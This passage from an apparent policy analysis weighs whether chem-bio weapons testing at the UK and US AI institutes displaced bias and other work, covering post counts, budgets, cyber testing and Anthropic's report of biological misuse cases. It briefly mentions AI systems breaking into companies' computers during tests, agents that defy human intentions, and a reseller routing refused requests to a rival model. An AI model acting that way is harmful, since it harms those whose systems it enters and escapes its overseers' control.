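Sorting the posts involves some judgement. For example, a post about models cheating in cyber tests counts here as misbehaviour but could count as cyber. Moving a few such posts would still leave chemistry and biology near the bottom. The two posts on chemistry and biology appeared on the same day.

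The small number of posts on chem-bio testing does not show that other work crowded it out, because the institute deliberately withholds details of its work on dual-use science. A large team that writes mostly for ministers and the security services could publish less than a small team that writes for academics. Posts also represent very different amounts of work. One may announce a partnership, while another summarises the large experiments on persuasion that appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers chemistry and biology, but its announcement is counted in the last row of the table.

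Counting posts is more useful for subjects that are not secret. The many posts on loss of control, and the fewer but regular posts on persuasion, are good evidence that weapons testing did not stop work on those subjects.

Bias is missing from the list, though it is not secret either. None of the titles or summaries of the 97 posts, which go back to February 2024, mentions it. This suggests that the institute may have given bias little attention even in the first year of that period, before ministers excluded the subject. But a summary can leave out a subject that the work covered. The February 2024 post on the institute's approach to evaluations introduced the paper that contained the bias study, and its summary did not mention bias.

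Vacancies are even harder to count fairly. In February 2024 the institute was looking for a head of engineering, a senior research scientist, and team leaders for cyber and safeguards. In the summer of 2026, besides the virologist, it was looking for a specialist in AI models built for biology, a job it advertised as *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. These adverts show that the chem-bio team was growing, but not that another team was shrinking, because one advert may fill several posts and a team with no adverts may be fully staffed.

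The same advert does give salaries. A researcher in the middle of the range earns about £110,000, and the institute adds about £18,000 for a pension. Ten such researchers would cost roughly £1.3 million a year, or about 2% of the UK institute's annual budget, which is about eight times the American institute's $10 million. This leaves out computing, contractors and secure buildings, but it suggests that hiring for chem-bio work need not have taken much money from other work in Britain. The same ten people would take about a sixth of the American budget, so if money has forced a choice between weapons and other subjects anywhere, it was probably there.

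British spending on alignment is also evidence against the idea that chemical and biological testing crowded out other risks generally. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a fund that the institute set up with outside partners, announced its first 60 grants and total funding of £27 million. Some of that money came from the partners, but the fund still shows that work on a risk other than weapons could attract large sums while the chem-bio team was expanding.

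### Did bias lose to weapons or to politics?

The low cost of the bias tests is the best clue to why ministers excluded them. Designing the teenagers' profiles for the careers study took skill, but the institute could then have tested each new model with them for very little money. An institute short of staff might have stopped developing new bias tests, but it would have had no financial reason to rule out the subject altogether, as Kyle did.

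The choice of replacement supports the same conclusion, because the government created a team on criminal misuse in the same announcement that excluded bias. If excluding bias freed any staff or money, the new team was the most obvious beneficiary. The chem-bio team already existed, and Kyle announced no expansion of it. He did give chemical and biological weapons a prominent place in his argument, listing them first among the serious risks in his letter explaining the new name (Kyle, 2025). They helped him justify the change, but that does not mean the chem-bio team needed the resources.

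Opinio Juris attributes the British turn to American influence, noting that Britain aligned itself with Washington's new priorities and joined it in refusing to sign the Paris statement that same week. The British government said it refused because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. Both explanations may be partly true, but both are political, and neither involves a shortage of biologists.

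In July 2025 Kyle similarly told the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to focus on defence and security, according to the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*. *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* reported that the institute had dropped projects on online safety, housing and health inequality. This looks like the same preference, though testing models for chemical and biological weapons risks was not the issue here. But the comparison is imperfect, because the institute had begun to reorganise around health, the environment and defence before Kyle stepped in, and the latter article does not say why the projects ended.

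The institute's work on bias seems to have faded during 2024, under a Conservative government and then a Labour one, before Donald Trump had won a second term, so Washington's dislike of the subject cannot easily explain the decline. A more likely cause is the institute's own view of which risks mattered most, reinforced by a new research leader with different interests. The priority given to severe harms may well have crowded out some bias research. That priority included chem-bio testing, cyber and autonomous systems, and nobody outside the institute can say how much each contributed to the loss. The 2025 ban was a political decision, but by then the institute was already doing little work on bias.

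### Is cyber now displacing biology?

If attention and testing time are limited, chem-bio testing can lose them to other work as well as take them from it. The American government's actions in 2026 are the best place to look for evidence of this.

Trump signed the executive order on early access to models on 2 June and directed his staff to write tests of hacking ability. They had finished the tests by 3 August. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had broken into other companies' computers during tests.

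Two days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), citing three people familiar with the plan, reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would cover the cybersecurity risks of the best American models and exempt open-weight ones. The official who confirmed the framework's completion gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the text remains unpublished.

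Outsiders cannot rule out that the framework has a section on biology. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the June order as an attempt to deal with catastrophic risks, which is a broader aim than preventing hacking. But every account of the framework's contents concerns cyber, and if the administration had also written tests for biological weapons and wanted credit for them, it would have had good reason to correct the press.

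The exemption for open-weight models could matter more for biology than for cybersecurity. Defenders can use an open model to find and fix software flaws, but they have no equally quick fix for a new virus. The exemption is easier to defend on practical grounds, since open models lag behind the best closed ones and many come from Chinese companies that might not join an American scheme.

Attention has moved in the same direction. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported in September that biological misuse had gained less attention as an existential risk than cyber-attacks or AI agents that defy human intentions. One reason it gave was that examples of such misuse had mostly come from research settings, not the real world. The increase in British posts on cyber, from none in 2025 to eight in 2026, fits this pattern.

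The shift is understandable because AI agents had recently broken into real companies, and officials could speak to the victims. But incidents are a poor guide to a danger that might first appear as a catastrophe. Unlike large hacks, a large pandemic may come without smaller ones to warn governments.

Biology returned to the White House's agenda on 6 October, when Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for stronger internal controls on biosecurity and other risks. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, objects that the accord largely leaves companies to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. So the White House has asked companies to supervise themselves on biology, while the most prominent government tests are for hacking.

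Cyber has clearly overtaken biology in public attention and in the White House's main testing scheme, but there is no sign that staff have been moved out of the institutes' biology teams to work on it. The British team was recruiting in the summer of 2026, and the American institute published its chemistry questions and its draft guidance on uplift studies that autumn. Cyber work may even help biology testing, because the computer systems testers build to study hacking agents can also run tests of agents that use biological software.

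### Whether the danger justifies the priority

Even if chem-bio testing took resources from other subjects, officials might have been right to allow it, depending partly on how real the danger is. The most detailed public evidence of actual use comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which details the five biological cases the company disclosed that September.

| Subject of the research | How the user employed Claude | What the safeguards did |
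|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Drafting a grant application through a reseller's platform | Blocked the requests; the platform was sending refused requests to a rival's model |
| Bird flu's adaptation to mammals | Weeks of planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Drafting a complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the plan was to weaken the virus |
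| Molecules derived from animal venoms | Building a catalogue and a design tool, with new medicines as the stated aim | Largely let it proceed |
| Redesigned toxins | Design work and progress reports for a national research programme | Largely let it proceed |

The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its services, and they or their suppliers had disguised the users' locations. Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm. It treats the cases as evidence that state institutions of concern were using its models for dual-use research, but explicitly not as evidence of an imminent threat. It examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

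Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who read the findings before their release, told The New York Times that they were "chilling". The findings are a reason for a government testing body to keep biologists on staff, since someone has to judge whether a plan to alter a virus is meant for a vaccine or for something harmful.

These cases are a weaker argument for the tests that the institutes have talked about most, because those tests measure whether a model could help a novice, and these users were professionals with laboratories. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had given limited, mainly clerical help. In the venom and toxin cases, its filters mostly let the requests through by design, because it had built them to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that filters cannot identify an expert's intentions and that companies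 would have to check who their users are. Testing such checks requires different work from writing harder virology questions.

Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of misuse, so it also allows a rough comparison between dangers. Criminals who used Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. A network of fake dating apps held conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A group in Yemen used Claude to help write guidance software for a rocket, but a test firing apparently failed. The biological cases have no known victims. A government that set its priorities by recorded harm would put hacking and fraud first, as British officials largely did in their 2023 ranking of risks.

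But a company's search for misuse can only find people who break its rules. It would not reveal a model that gives worse advice to poor people, however many it affected. Such records therefore make deliberate misuse more visible than other dangers, and they cannot settle whether weapons or bias deserves more attention.

Nathan Paxton, who directs biological policy at NTI, is more sceptical about what the cases mean. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, he argues that we can infer almost nothing about people's intent from their use of a biological tool, and that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable compared with the alternatives. Whether a state seeks them depends on its wider strategy and its beliefs about its rivals. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was locking them out of an overwhelmingly powerful technology, they might suspect American intentions in biology as well, and each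 side's precautions could alarm the other.

If Paxton is right, perception may drive the danger more than capability does. Testing a model cannot measure a government's fears, so diplomacy might be the better investment for state programmes. Paxton's argument applies much less well to terrorists. They do not have to worry about an arms race, and lack of knowledge about how to make the weapon holds many of them back. Chem-bio testing was designed mainly with people like them in mind.

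Expert opinion supports giving some priority to biology, but less to chemistry. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology asked over 100 national security specialists about AI. 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. Their main worry was pandemics, not chemical attacks. National security specialists may be quicker than others to see such threats, and "meaningfully" could mean a small increase. Even so, their greater concern about pandemics is somewhat at odds with the American government's decision to make chemistry the first subject of its joint question-writing.

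An institute should also assign its next researcher according to how much that person would add, not the size of the danger. A tenth virologist may add less than a first specialist in bias, even if a pandemic would do far more harm than biased careers advice. The case for hiring another biologist is strongest for work only the state can do, such as work involving secret intelligence about weapons. It is weaker for writing another set of knowledge questions that the best models will soon answer correctly.

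Panjabi, who led biosecurity at the White House under President Biden, suggests making such decisions less arbitrary by agreeing in advance on what would trigger action. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and Panjabi's team had to decide whether to alert the government to a possible pandemic. They had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. They found no sign of it, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president.

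He proposes similar triggers for AI. One is evidence that someone without advanced training has used a model to solve experimental problems that once required an expert. Another is that someone orders a dangerous AI-designed sequence from a company that makes DNA. A third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He pairs each trigger with a response, such as independent testing before release or wider screening of DNA orders. He thinks AI has not yet removed the physical barriers to making a pathogen.

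Triggers like these would give the institutes a public reason to move more people into biology if stronger models brought novices close to success in the laboratory. If repeated trials found that beginners still failed there, ministers could ask whether some of the people working on biology would be more useful elsewhere.
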